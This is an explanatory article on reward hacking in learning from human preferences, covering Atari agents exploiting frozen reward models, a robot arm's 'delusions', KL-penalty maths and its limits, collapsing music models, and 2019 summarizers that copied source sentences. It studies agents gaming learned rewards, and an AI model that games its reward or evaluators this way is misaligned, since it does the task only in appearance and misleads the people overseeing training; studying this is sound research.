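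Suppose an agent knows one good behavior that is worth 2, and the reward model scores it correctly. The agent also tries some unfamiliar behaviors that are all worth 0. The reward model's errors on these are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent tries 10 of them, the highest score will be about 1.5 on average, so it will usually keep the good behavior. If it tries 1,000, the highest score will be about 3.2 on average, and it will usually switch to a worthless behavior. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but the agent tends to find a larger error when it tries more behaviors.

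This roughly matches the curves for the three games, since the score fell once the agent had found an exploit. Real errors are more systematic than the random ones in this example. A reward model that scores near misses as hits will overrate a whole family of behaviors, and small improvements can lead the agent toward them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* adds that an agent might learn to produce adversarial inputs, which fool a neural network through small, specially chosen changes. But an agent cannot set the screen's pixels directly, so it has to reach such an input by playing the game.

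Ibarz and colleagues reported no comparable collapse in the other six games. The experiment also started a new agent when it stopped the labels, and that agent could explore along a different path. The original agent might have kept playing well against the same frozen reward model.

### What fresh labels can fix

In the key example, continuing labels would correct the reward model. When the agent begins to approach the key without grabbing it, some of these near misses appear in the clips. The judge compares a near miss with a clip in which nothing happens, and calls a tie because the agent scores in neither. The reward model had predicted a 65% preference for the near miss, so fitting the tie lowers the reward for the approach. Comparisons between near misses and real grabs raise the reward for the grab. Once near misses are no longer rewarded, the policy moves away from them.

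Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the labels had stopped. When labels continued, agents sometimes found exploits that temporarily lowered the game score while raising the predicted reward, especially when some labels were wrong. The team concluded that keeping a person in the training loop is effective at preventing exploitation in Atari games.

The correction depends on the exploit appearing in the labeled clips. Under the full schedule, the judge made roughly 53 comparisons per round at the start of training but about 5 per round at the end. Five comparisons show 10 of the roughly 4,000 clips in a round. Those 10 clips will almost certainly include an exploit that takes up half of the agent's play, but there is only about a 10% chance that they include one that takes up 1%. Ibarz and colleagues likewise wrote that a judge can label exploits once they "feature significantly"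 in the agent's behavior.

Even online training includes periods without new labels, though they are much shorter than in the frozen-model experiment. The synthetic judge labeled clips after every round, but human judges labeled them only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The policy trained for about 1.2 million steps between human labeling sessions.

Pairwise comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than another, however many labels arrive. When the alternative is worth 10 points, a clip worth 11 gets the same label as a clip worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to receive comparisons that link the values in between. This contributed to poor play in Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies and collects divers. The comparisons did not convey how much more it was worth to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface.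 The team had also replaced the usual breaks between games with a small penalty, and an agent that stayed underwater until it died gained more from extra shooting than it lost to the penalty. The agents never learned to surface, even with continuing labels. They averaged about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the same learning algorithm trained on the actual score.

Labels of this kind also come only after the behavior has happened. This is harmless in a video game, where researchers can restart a failed episode, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that a physical robot could break itself or injure somebody before a judge saw the clip. The paper suggests asking people about hypothetical situations in advance, but notes that generated videos of situations the agent has never visited might omit important details or make no sense to the judges. It also suggests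 training separate agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model so that people can label what they find, though this could require more labels than a project can obtain. The paper describes reward exploitation as possibly the method's greatest weakness, and says it is an open question whether people can overcome it in practice by improving the reward model.

### When people replaced the program

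Ibarz and colleagues also ran the nine games with human judges, contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning. In most games, the agents did about as well as with synthetic labels. They did better in Beamrider, probably because the judges rewarded useful steps toward scoring. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The team estimated that 5 to 10% of the human labels were mistakes, then added mistakes to the synthetic labels to measure the effect. This made little difference in most games, but the agent did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge. That game had few informative comparisons, so each wrong one probably had more influence.

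In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalized the player's death, so the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent therefore sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

This resembles the 2017 volleys but has a different cause. In 2017, the reward model overvalued hits that the synthetic judge did not prefer for their own sake, and new labels could correct it. Here the judges themselves preferred hits, so more of their labels would have strengthened the preference. Measured against the game score, this was an evaluator error.

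The judges also tried to help the agent explore by favoring clips in which it seemed to be heading in a particular direction. The team had expected this to help in the difficult games, but it created what they called "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behavior. Demonstrations guided the agent better because they showed it whole routes through the game. The team checked the reward models using only one run per game with human labels, so the exact differences between games are less certain than the general pattern.

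### The same problem on a real robot

When Stiennon and colleagues ran into a related problem with summaries in 2020, they cited an example from robotics. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained a robot arm at DeepMind to lift and stack objects using rewards learned from people.

Instead of comparing clips, their judges watched a video of the robot and drew a curve showing how close it was to finishing the task at each moment, a method the team called reward sketching. One person could annotate hundreds of frames per minute this way. The judges agreed well about which moments in a video were better than others but used the scale differently, so the team trained the reward model mainly on the order of frames within each video. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another,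 the reward model had to score the first frame at least 0.1 higher. Another rule pushed the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and those of other frames below 0.7.

The reward model then scored a large archive of past robot recordings, and a new policy learned from this archive without moving the robot, a method called batch reinforcement learning. Training included no new labels or experience that could show when a highly scored movement failed in practice. The researchers discovered these failures when they ran the finished policy on the robot.

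Cabi and colleagues report that in early rounds the policies often exploited "delusions", their word for high predicted rewards for undesired behavior. To fix a delusion, a person sketched new reward curves for some episodes that showed it. The team then retrained the reward model on these curves and trained a new policy. Each task usually took two or three such cycles. Ziegler and colleagues' term for this kind of procedure, in their work on language models, was batched collection.

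After these cycles, the robot lifted a green block in 80% of trials under normal conditions and stacked it on a red one in 60%. With green objects it had never seen, the rates were 50% and 40%. The improvement cannot be credited entirely to fixing delusions, because each cycle also gave the policy more robot recordings to learn from. The team did not report how many delusions they found or what the robot did in each.

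A robot experiment from the same year shows more clearly what such an error can look like. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, researchers trained a classifier on images of a finished task, a green object standing on a red marker, and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that raised the estimate to 100% without completing the task. The classifier's training data had included no failures of that kind. The classifier was not trained on human comparisons of clips, so this kind of exploitation does not depend on learning from preferences.

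Cabi and colleagues returned to online labels for one task, inserting a USB key into a computer. They started with 100 demonstrations, and a person kept adding sketches while the policy trained on the robot. In three repetitions, the average success rate passed 80% within eight hours, with about 65 additional sketches each time. The result shows that continuous correction is practical on a real robot, but how much it contributed to the success is unknown because the team did not train the same policy with a frozen reward model.

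## What is the KL penalty, and where did it come from?

During training, the KL penalty lowers the policy's reward when it moves away from the model that training started from. This makes the policy less likely to reach outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly, whereas new labels correct the reward model only after a policy has begun to exploit it. The penalty suits language models because the starting model already produces passable text. An Atari agent with random initial weights presses buttons at random, so keeping it close to its starting point has little benefit.

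### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Take a prompt $x$ and a possible continuation $y$. The policy writes $y$ with probability $\pi(y|x)$, and the reference policy, the language model before reinforcement learning, writes it with probability $\rho(y|x)$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over texts the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for a text divided by the reference's. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference writes a happy continuation 40% of the time and a neutral one 60%, while the policy writes them 80% and 20% of the time. The policy is twice as likely as the reference to write the happy text ($\ln 2 \approx 0.69$) and a third as likely to write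 the neutral one ($\ln \tfrac13 \approx -1.10$). The divergence is 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10, or about 0.33 nats.

Because the average runs over what the policy writes, the divergence can stay small when the policy gives up most of the reference's variety, but it is large when the policy writes what the reference almost never writes. A policy that always writes the same text $y$ has a divergence of $-\ln \rho(y|x)$. That is 0.9 nats if the reference writes the text 40% of the time, and 27.6 nats if it writes the text once in a trillion tries.

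Ziegler and colleagues subtract this cost from the reward model's score $r$ and train the policy on the result:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The average of $R$ over the policy's texts is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference's texts. With $\beta = 0.1$, each nat therefore subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation of reward.

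### The policy that the penalty favors

A short calculation gives the best possible policy under this reward. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\rho) + \beta\log Z$. Putting that into the expected penalized reward of any policy $\pi$ gives

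$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the total otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Each text's probability under $\pi^*$ is proportional to its probability under the reference times $e^{r/\beta}$. If one text scores higher than another by $\beta$, its odds relative to the other are about 2.7 times what they were under the reference.

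An invented example shows how the outcome depends on $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has only four possible continuations. A neutral one has a reference probability of 0.60 and a reward of 0, a happy one has a probability of 0.39 and a reward of 1, and a sexually explicit one has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of −3. The fourth is gibberish, which the reference model would write with probability $10^{-12}$ and which the reward model wrongly scores at 5.

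| $\beta$ | Neutral | Happy | Explicit | Gibberish | Average learned reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | ≈ 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 36% | 64% | 0.03% | ≈ 0 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 83% | 0.0007% | ≈ 0 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 98.9% | ≈ 0 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.1% | 50.5% | ≈ 0 | 49.4% | 2.97 | 13.4 |
| 0.1 | ≈ 0 | 0.0002% | ≈ 0 | 99.9998% | 5.00 | 27.6 |

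At $\beta = 0.5$, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1 for the neutral text, 7.4 for the happy one and 22,000 for the gibberish. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 2.88 and 0.00000002, so the happy text gets about 83% of the probability. The gibberish gets almost none, despite having five times the happy text's reward, because a factor of 22,000 is too small to offset a reference probability of one in a trillion.

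As $\beta$ falls, the factors grow exponentially and the reference probabilities stay the same. The gibberish draws level with the happy text when $e^{4/\beta} = 0.39 \times 10^{12}$, which happens at $\beta \approx 0.15$. The change is abrupt. At 0.2 the policy looks excellent, and at 0.1 it writes almost nothing but gibberish, while the learned reward rises the whole way and gives no warning. (The explicit text plays no part here, but a sign error later made such text the winner.)

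### Melodies and molecules

The idea behind the KL penalty is older than reward models for text. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) traces it to KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a given prior policy. It cites work by Todorov from 2007 and by Kappen, Rawlik and others from 2012. The paper's contribution, presented at a conference in 2017, was to use a trained neural network as the prior and improve its output with reinforcement learning.

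The team first trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its tunes wandered, and 63% of their notes belonged to a stretch that repeated one note excessively. The researchers then wrote a reward from rules of music theory. It favored melodies that stayed in key, resolved large leaps and repeated short motifs, and it deducted 100 points for each excessive repetition. They maximized

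$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{c} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$$

which has the same optimum as the 2019 objective with $\beta = c$. For the melodies they set $c$ to 0.5.

Excessive repetition fell to nearly zero, and the share of notes in a motif rose from 6% to about 70% or more. A comparison network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the original model gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as random choices among the 38 possible actions. In a listening test with 192 ratings, people significantly preferred the penalized models' melodies to those of the original network. The test did not include the model trained on rules alone, so it does not show how much worse the music would have been without the penalty.

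The full penalty, $-\log(\pi/\rho)$, equals $\log\rho - \log\pi$. The $\log\rho$ part rewards outputs that are likely under the reference model, and the $-\log\pi$ part rewards variety. Jaques and colleagues also tested a version with only $\log\rho$, and listeners liked its melodies about as much as those from the best version with both parts. Variety may have mattered less here because the team added some randomness back when generating the melodies.

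The second task was to write chemical formulas for drug-like molecules as strings of characters. The reward came from software that checked whether a string described a valid molecule and estimated how drug-like and easy to make it was. The network found two loopholes. It wrote "N" over and over, or it wrote long chains of carbon, which scored unrealistically high on one measure. The researchers closed both by hand, adding penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for runs of carbon longer than any in the training data. It is unclear from the paper whether the KL penalty was active when the loopholes appeared, but the researchers evidently did not rely on it to close them.

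Even the final model tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules. The share of valid strings rose from 30% to 36%, but a general drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings are more likely to be valid and that carbon is very common in the reference model's output. The penalty did little to discourage these molecules because the reference model already gave their ingredients a high probability.

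### Chatbots that asked too many questions

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, and trained new chatbots on this fixed collection. The rewards came from a program rather than from comparisons. The program scored signs of enjoyment in the person's replies, such as positive sentiment, length and the number of times the person typed "ha". It also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, as good listeners do.

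Training on a fixed collection of conversations causes a similar problem to training against a frozen reward model. The learning algorithm overestimates the future reward of some unusual words and learns to produce them, and there are no new conversations to correct the error. Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the chatbot's language close to the data.

Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. With the penalty, it wrote understandable sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Ninety crowd workers talked to the chatbots and rated them on five qualities, each on a seven-point scale. Three methods without the KL penalty got totals of 10.6 to 11.9 out of 35, and three with it got 14.0 to 14.7, a statistically significant difference.

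According to a footnote in the paper, the penalized chatbots drew more positive reactions from people than the reference model did, but people did not rate their quality any higher. The penalty had prevented most of the damage the reward could do, but the reward's remaining influence did not improve the conversations. The team blamed the rewards, which covered only part of what makes a good conversation.

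### How Ziegler and colleagues used it

Ziegler and colleagues credit both earlier papers for the penalty. Their own contribution, in September 2019, was to combine it with a reward model trained on human comparisons and with GPT-2, a large language model for its time. The penalty was therefore already part of the method when Stiennon and colleagues produced their overoptimized summaries in 2020. They varied $\beta$ and measured what happens when the penalty is weak.

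The 2019 paper gives the penalty three purposes. It encourages variety, through the $-\log\pi$ term. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, which guards against reward model error. In the tasks where GPT-2 continued a passage in a certain style, the penalty was also part of the task definition. The judges chose the happiest or most vividly descriptive text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. The judges might never have marked text down for incoherence in their labels, because the texts they compared were mostly coherent already.

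To show what happens without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the model trained on human comparisons with a mock reward from a classifier they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The unpenalized policy responded to each of the three published prompts with the same words: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this sort of text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

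The team then repeated the run with only a bonus for variety, which kept the $-\log\pi$ part of the penalty and dropped $\log\rho$. The new policy wrote slightly more varied gibberish and got the same score. The reduced version in *Sequence Tutor* had instead kept $\log\rho$ and dropped $-\log\pi$. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but both results suggest that most of the protection comes from keeping the policy to text that is likely under the reference model.

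With the mock reward, Ziegler and colleagues could also compare their policies with the theoretical optimum. They sampled many continuations from the reference, weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and calculated the average reward and the KL divergence. Repeating this for different values of $\beta$ gives a curve of the highest reward available at each divergence. As the divergence increases, this reward rises and the samples become less natural. Policies trained on 2 million continuations got much less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

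The estimate works only at moderate divergences. At 10 nats, a typical text from the policy is about $e^{10}$ (22,000) times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so it takes tens of thousands of samples from the reference to find a few like it. At 20 nats, it would take hundreds of millions.

The classifier's score is the goal in both the samples and the curve. They show that weakening the penalty raises the score and makes the text stranger, but they cannot show at what point people would begin to prefer the reference.

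### Holding the divergence at a target

Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

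The error $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, limited to 20% in either direction. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The relative error is 50%, the limit reduces it to 20%, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the policy is at 6.3 nats, $\beta$ rises by 0.5%. $\beta$ therefore changes slowly, and doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for happy text. The summarization runs instead used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

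A target limits runaway reward in a way that a fixed $\beta$ does not. In the four-continuation example, a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 gives the gibberish nearly all the probability. With a target of 10 nats, the controller would raise $\beta$ until the gibberish had about 36%. This is still far too much, because the divergence is an average, and a policy can meet the target even when a minority of terrible texts accounts for most of the divergence.

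The KL term for real gibberish is usually much larger than in the example. The continuations in these tasks were 24 tokens long, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the reference model gave each token of a text no more probability than a random pick from the vocabulary would, the KL term for the whole text would be about 260 nats. A policy whose KL term averaged 10 nats could then write such texts at most 4% of the time.

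### Music that collapsed anyway

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, tried OpenAI's published code on folk tunes between November 2019 and January 2020. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, his account of the work, describes a small GPT-2 model that wrote tunes in ABC notation, a text format for music. Branwen rated roughly 7,400 pairs of tunes himself in about 23 rounds, which took more than 40 hours.

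He found that the default penalty left the policy almost no room to explore, so he lowered the starting value of $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.02 and raised the target from 6 nats to 25. His tunes were up to 256 tokens long, and at that length the new target allowed about 0.1 nats per token, compared with 0.25 for a 24-token continuation at 6 nats. The default may have seemed so strict because it spread the same 6 nats over a much longer text.

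The policy repeatedly collapsed. After thousands of training steps, it would settle on a tune repeating one note or a short phrase, which the reward model scored highly. When Branwen rated such tunes as losers and retrained the reward model, that pattern disappeared, but a day or two later the next run collapsed into another one. The patterns gradually became more complex. He also listed more than a hundred telltale snippets so that a script could mark down tunes containing them, but the collapses continued.

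Branwen then went back to a stronger penalty, as in OpenAI's setup. The runs stayed stable for a long time and then collapsed suddenly. In a final blind test, he preferred the trained model's tunes to the original model's in 93 of 210 comparisons (44%), so three months of work had brought no improvement.

One plausible explanation is that the KL penalty for repetition is small. Language models are prone to loops, and once a phrase has occurred several times, the reference assigns a high probability to another repeat. If it gives each of 240 repeated tokens a probability of 97%, they add only about 7 nats to the penalty, whereas 240 random tokens would add about 2,600. A repetitive tune can therefore be bad music and still be close to the reference. The slow controller may also have reacted too late to a sudden collapse.

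The experiment does not isolate the penalty's effect. Branwen thought the main problem was a poor reward model with too few ratings. The tunes in each of his pairs were also unrelated, while OpenAI's judges compared continuations of the same passage. Such continuations differ in fewer ways, so each choice is more informative. For a while, a leftover rule in the code also gave a score of −1 to any text without a period, which included almost every tune. Still, his results show that new labels and a KL penalty together do not always prevent exploitation.

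### Closeness is not quality

The penalty depends only on $\pi$ and $\rho$, neither of which contains any information about whether the reward is right. If the gibberish in the four-continuation example were instead a brilliant joke that deserved its 5 points, and the reference still wrote it once in a trillion tries, every number in the table would stay the same. A penalty strong enough to keep out the gibberish would therefore also keep out the joke.

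The opposite problem occurs when the reward is too high for outputs the reference model already produces often. If judges trust answers with exact dates, and the reference model often includes exact dates, the policy can shift toward them with a KL divergence of less than a nat. The penalty slows this shift but can't detect that it is a mistake. The carbon-heavy molecules and the repetitive tunes are similar cases, because the reference model already tended to produce what the designers didn't want.

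A third limit is that a KL penalty can fail to prevent extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, identifies when this happens. The condition depends on the tail of the reward's distribution on the reference's own texts, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If errors in the reward have a heavy tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence whose texts are no better, on average, than the reference's.

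To see why, suppose a policy copies the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise samples texts from the top trillionth of the reference's scores. Its divergence is about 0.001 × $\ln(10^{9})$, or 0.02 nats, whatever those scores are. If the tail is light, with a chance $e^{-t}$ of a score above $t$, the top trillionth begins at 27.6, and the average reward rises by about 0.03. If the tail is heavy, with a chance of $1/t^3$, the top trillionth begins at 10,000, and the average reward rises by at least 10. The difference is larger for rarer texts. If the policy draws 0.04% of its output from the top $10^{-24}$, the divergence is again about 0.02 nats, but the average reward rises by at least 40,000 under the heavy tail and by about 0.02 under the light one.

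The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because the sum $Z$ becomes infinite for every $\beta$. No penalty of this form then gives a stable optimum, however strong it is.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors have a light tail and are independent of a text's true value, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach ever higher true value. They examined existing reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. This is the best available evidence against their own warning, at least for the models they tested. A language model with a length limit can also write only finitely many texts, so its highest possible score is finite and the theorem applies only as an approximation.

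But a light tail is not enough by itself, and the second condition is hard to meet. In the four-continuation example, the highest reward is 5, so the tail is as light as possible, but the gibberish still takes over when $\beta$ is small because the worst text has the largest error. The errors in the Atari experiments were also concentrated on particular worthless behaviors, such as near misses, rather than spread evenly over good and bad play.

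More recent theory has looked for a stricter measure of distance. One candidate is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi,\rho) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\rho(y|x)} - 1$$

which divides by the reference's probability instead of taking a logarithm, so the cost of very rare texts rises far more steeply. With this penalty in place of the KL divergence, a text's probability at the optimum grows in proportion to its reward rather than exponentially. In the four-continuation example at $\beta = 0.1$, the gibberish's share falls from 99.9998% to about two in a hundred billion. A bound on this divergence also limits how much average reward a policy can gain from errors, provided that the reward's variance under the reference is finite, and many heavy-tailed distributions meet that condition.

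*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) uses this property to argue for a chi-squared penalty when a reward tracks the true goal well on the reference policy's behavior but may stop doing so under optimization. It reports that this penalty reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty in four settings, including training a language model on human feedback. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee against overoptimization for a related method that trains on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Neither result removes the basic trade-off, since the brilliant joke would also end up with a share of two in a hundred billion.

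## Why did the 2019 summarization models copy whole sentences?

The 2019 summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source because the labelers preferred copied sentences, even to human-written summaries that the researchers thought were better. Ziegler and colleagues trained the models with a KL penalty and a steady supply of new labels, but neither safeguard could prevent the copying.

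### The experiment

The team started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In some runs, the model summarized Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In others, it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which come with human-written highlights. Researchers call these human-written summaries references. The team cut each post or article to at most 500 tokens and added "TL;DR:" at the end, and the model continued with up to 75 tokens.

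Freelancers working through the labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and each main run used 60,000 of these choices. The team collected the labels online and retrained the reward model 19 times as they came in. Three quarters of the labels gathered during training arrived by the halfway point.

For comparison, the team trained a supervised model to imitate the reference summaries, and another to imitate them first and then train on preferences. The simplest comparison, lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the source. Labelers compared pairs of methods on 1,024 texts, with three votes per text. The table combines their votes with figures from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post announcing the work. Each cell lists the Reddit result, then the news result.

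| Source of the summary | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries, out of 30 | Labelers preferred the preference-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised model | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised, then preferences | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Preferences only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| References | 1% / 3% | no count | 96% / 84% |
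| Lead-3 | all | no count | 45% / 40% |

The model trained only on preferences copied far more than any other model. Labelers strongly preferred its summaries to the reference summaries, but they slightly preferred those of lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text. The researchers disagreed with the labelers about the references, finding them accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

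Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they varied where they copied from. On news articles, 78% of the summaries began with the article's first three words. This fell to 1.4% for articles that opened with a label such as "Winner:", which would be a bad way to start a summary. But the original GPT-2 also avoided such openings, so the team could not show that the reward model had learned to do more than reward copying.

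### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

One explanation is that the labelers followed the researchers' written instructions. The researchers described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as containing information that was not in the text, but they did not mention copying. A sentence copied from the source is usually accurate, while the other models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together.

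The original GPT-2 already copied sometimes. If each summary is treated as a single sentence, about 28% of the first news comparisons and 14% of the first Reddit comparisons would have included a copied option. The copied summaries were accurate, so labelers picked them and training made copying more common. The KL penalty probably did little to stop this, because a language model that has begun to copy a sentence gives the remaining words a high probability.

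The accuracy counts make it possible to check how far this explanation goes. Suppose labelers cared only about accuracy and tossed a coin when two summaries were both accurate or both inaccurate. They would then prefer the copying model to the supervised one 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 67% on news. The real figures were 97% and 80%, so accuracy could account for much of the preference, though not all of it. (The counts cover only 30 texts per dataset, so the estimates are rough.)

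The reference summaries don't fit this explanation. The same labelers chose the copying model over them 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. If the references were all accurate, as the researchers' remarks suggest, they would have chosen it at most 43% and 48% of the time. Something other than accuracy must have counted against the references or in favor of copying.

### Copying as a shortcut for the labelers

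The researchers' other explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly. A labeler can check for copying by finding the same words in the source, which is faster than reading the source, understanding it and comparing it with a paraphrase. OpenAI described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

The two explanations overlap, since checking for copying is also a quick way to check accuracy. The fault lay mainly in the instructions if labelers read carefully and chose copied sentences because they were true, but in how the labelers worked if they skipped the reading. Either way, the copying was an evaluator error, because the reward model learned a preference that was really in the labels. These labelers had the text in front of them, whereas the people who judged the robot's false grasp probably couldn't see what they needed.

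The votes for lead-3 are strong evidence that labelers themselves liked copied text. Lead-3 has no learned policy and no reward model to exploit. It copies the first three sentences whatever they say, so a greeting can take up a third of a summary. Labelers still preferred it to the reference summaries 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news. The copying model had therefore found a kind of text that labelers liked anyway, rather than an unusual one that the reward model overrated. Its skill in choosing which sentences to copy did not win it more votes than lead-3. The small gap between the two is weak evidence of a real difference, because training runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, for example, the model trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000 by 60% to 40%.

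However, even careful labelers might well have preferred lead-3's three copied sentences to the reference summaries, many of which were poor. One Reddit user summarized a long post about a favorite musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The generated summaries shown to labelers were also 55 to 75 tokens long, probably longer than many Reddit references, so they had more room for detail.

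The news references had problems too. When Stiennon and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with carefully trained labelers, they also found a preference for lead-3, which scored 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54 for the references. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, but it still scored slightly higher (5.68) after a statistical adjustment for length. The researchers then reviewed 143 of the comparisons and found 20 in which labelers had preferred lead-3 by at least three points. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

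On news, the 2019 labelers may therefore have been partly right and the researchers too generous to the references. On Reddit posts, however, the 2019 labelers preferred lead-3 to the references almost every time, while the trained labelers in 2020 gave simple copying methods poor marks. The 2020 team had removed very short references and other low-quality ones, which explains some of the reversal. But filtering the references cannot explain why labelers gave copied text low marks when they rated it on its own. We would expect those low marks if the 2019 labelers had relied on shortcuts.

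### What the agreement rates show

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often people picked the same text out of four. Two of the researchers labeled 100 comparisons per task that five Scale labelers had already answered. The last row of the table is a calculation explained below.

| Who picked the same text | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
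| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Two labelers, if they differed from researchers only by guessing | 35% | 30% |

(The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its appendix lists these as the figures for two labelers.)

On Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other far more often than with labelers, whose choices matched theirs on 38% of comparisons. Carelessness could produce such a gap. If a labeler judged like a researcher some of the time and guessed the rest of the time, they would have to judge like a researcher on about 36% of comparisons to reach that 38% agreement. Two such labelers would both judge like researchers on only 13% of comparisons, and would agree with each other on about 30%.

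Labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time, with a standard error of 2 points. This is much more than if they had judged as the researchers did but sometimes guessed, which suggests that they shared a criterion the researchers did not use. For happy continuations, the same calculation predicts 35% agreement, close to the observed 38%, so guessing explains most of the disagreement on that task.

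The rates do not show what the shared criterion was. The 100 Reddit comparisons used only summaries from the original GPT-2, which copied about 4% of its sentences, so copying can explain only part of the agreement. Labelers may also have favored longer summaries or those that reused many of the post's words. The researchers' figures also have standard errors of 5 points, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

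Scale's quality control may have spread a preference for copied text to more labelers. A few trusted labelers learned the task from the instructions and examples. Scale made test questions from comparisons that several of them agreed on, then removed freelancers who did badly. This catches people who guess, but if the trusted labelers favored copied text, a freelancer who did the same would pass. Scale sometimes also checked quality against the researchers' own labels, but only on a few examples.

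### Why the online pipeline hid the problem

Labelers approved of the summarization models' copying in each new round, so collecting more labels did not correct it. New labels had corrected most of the Atari exploits because the evaluators disliked what the agents had learned. The team measured progress by asking the same labelers to compare the current policy's summaries with those of the original GPT-2, so more copying looked like better performance.

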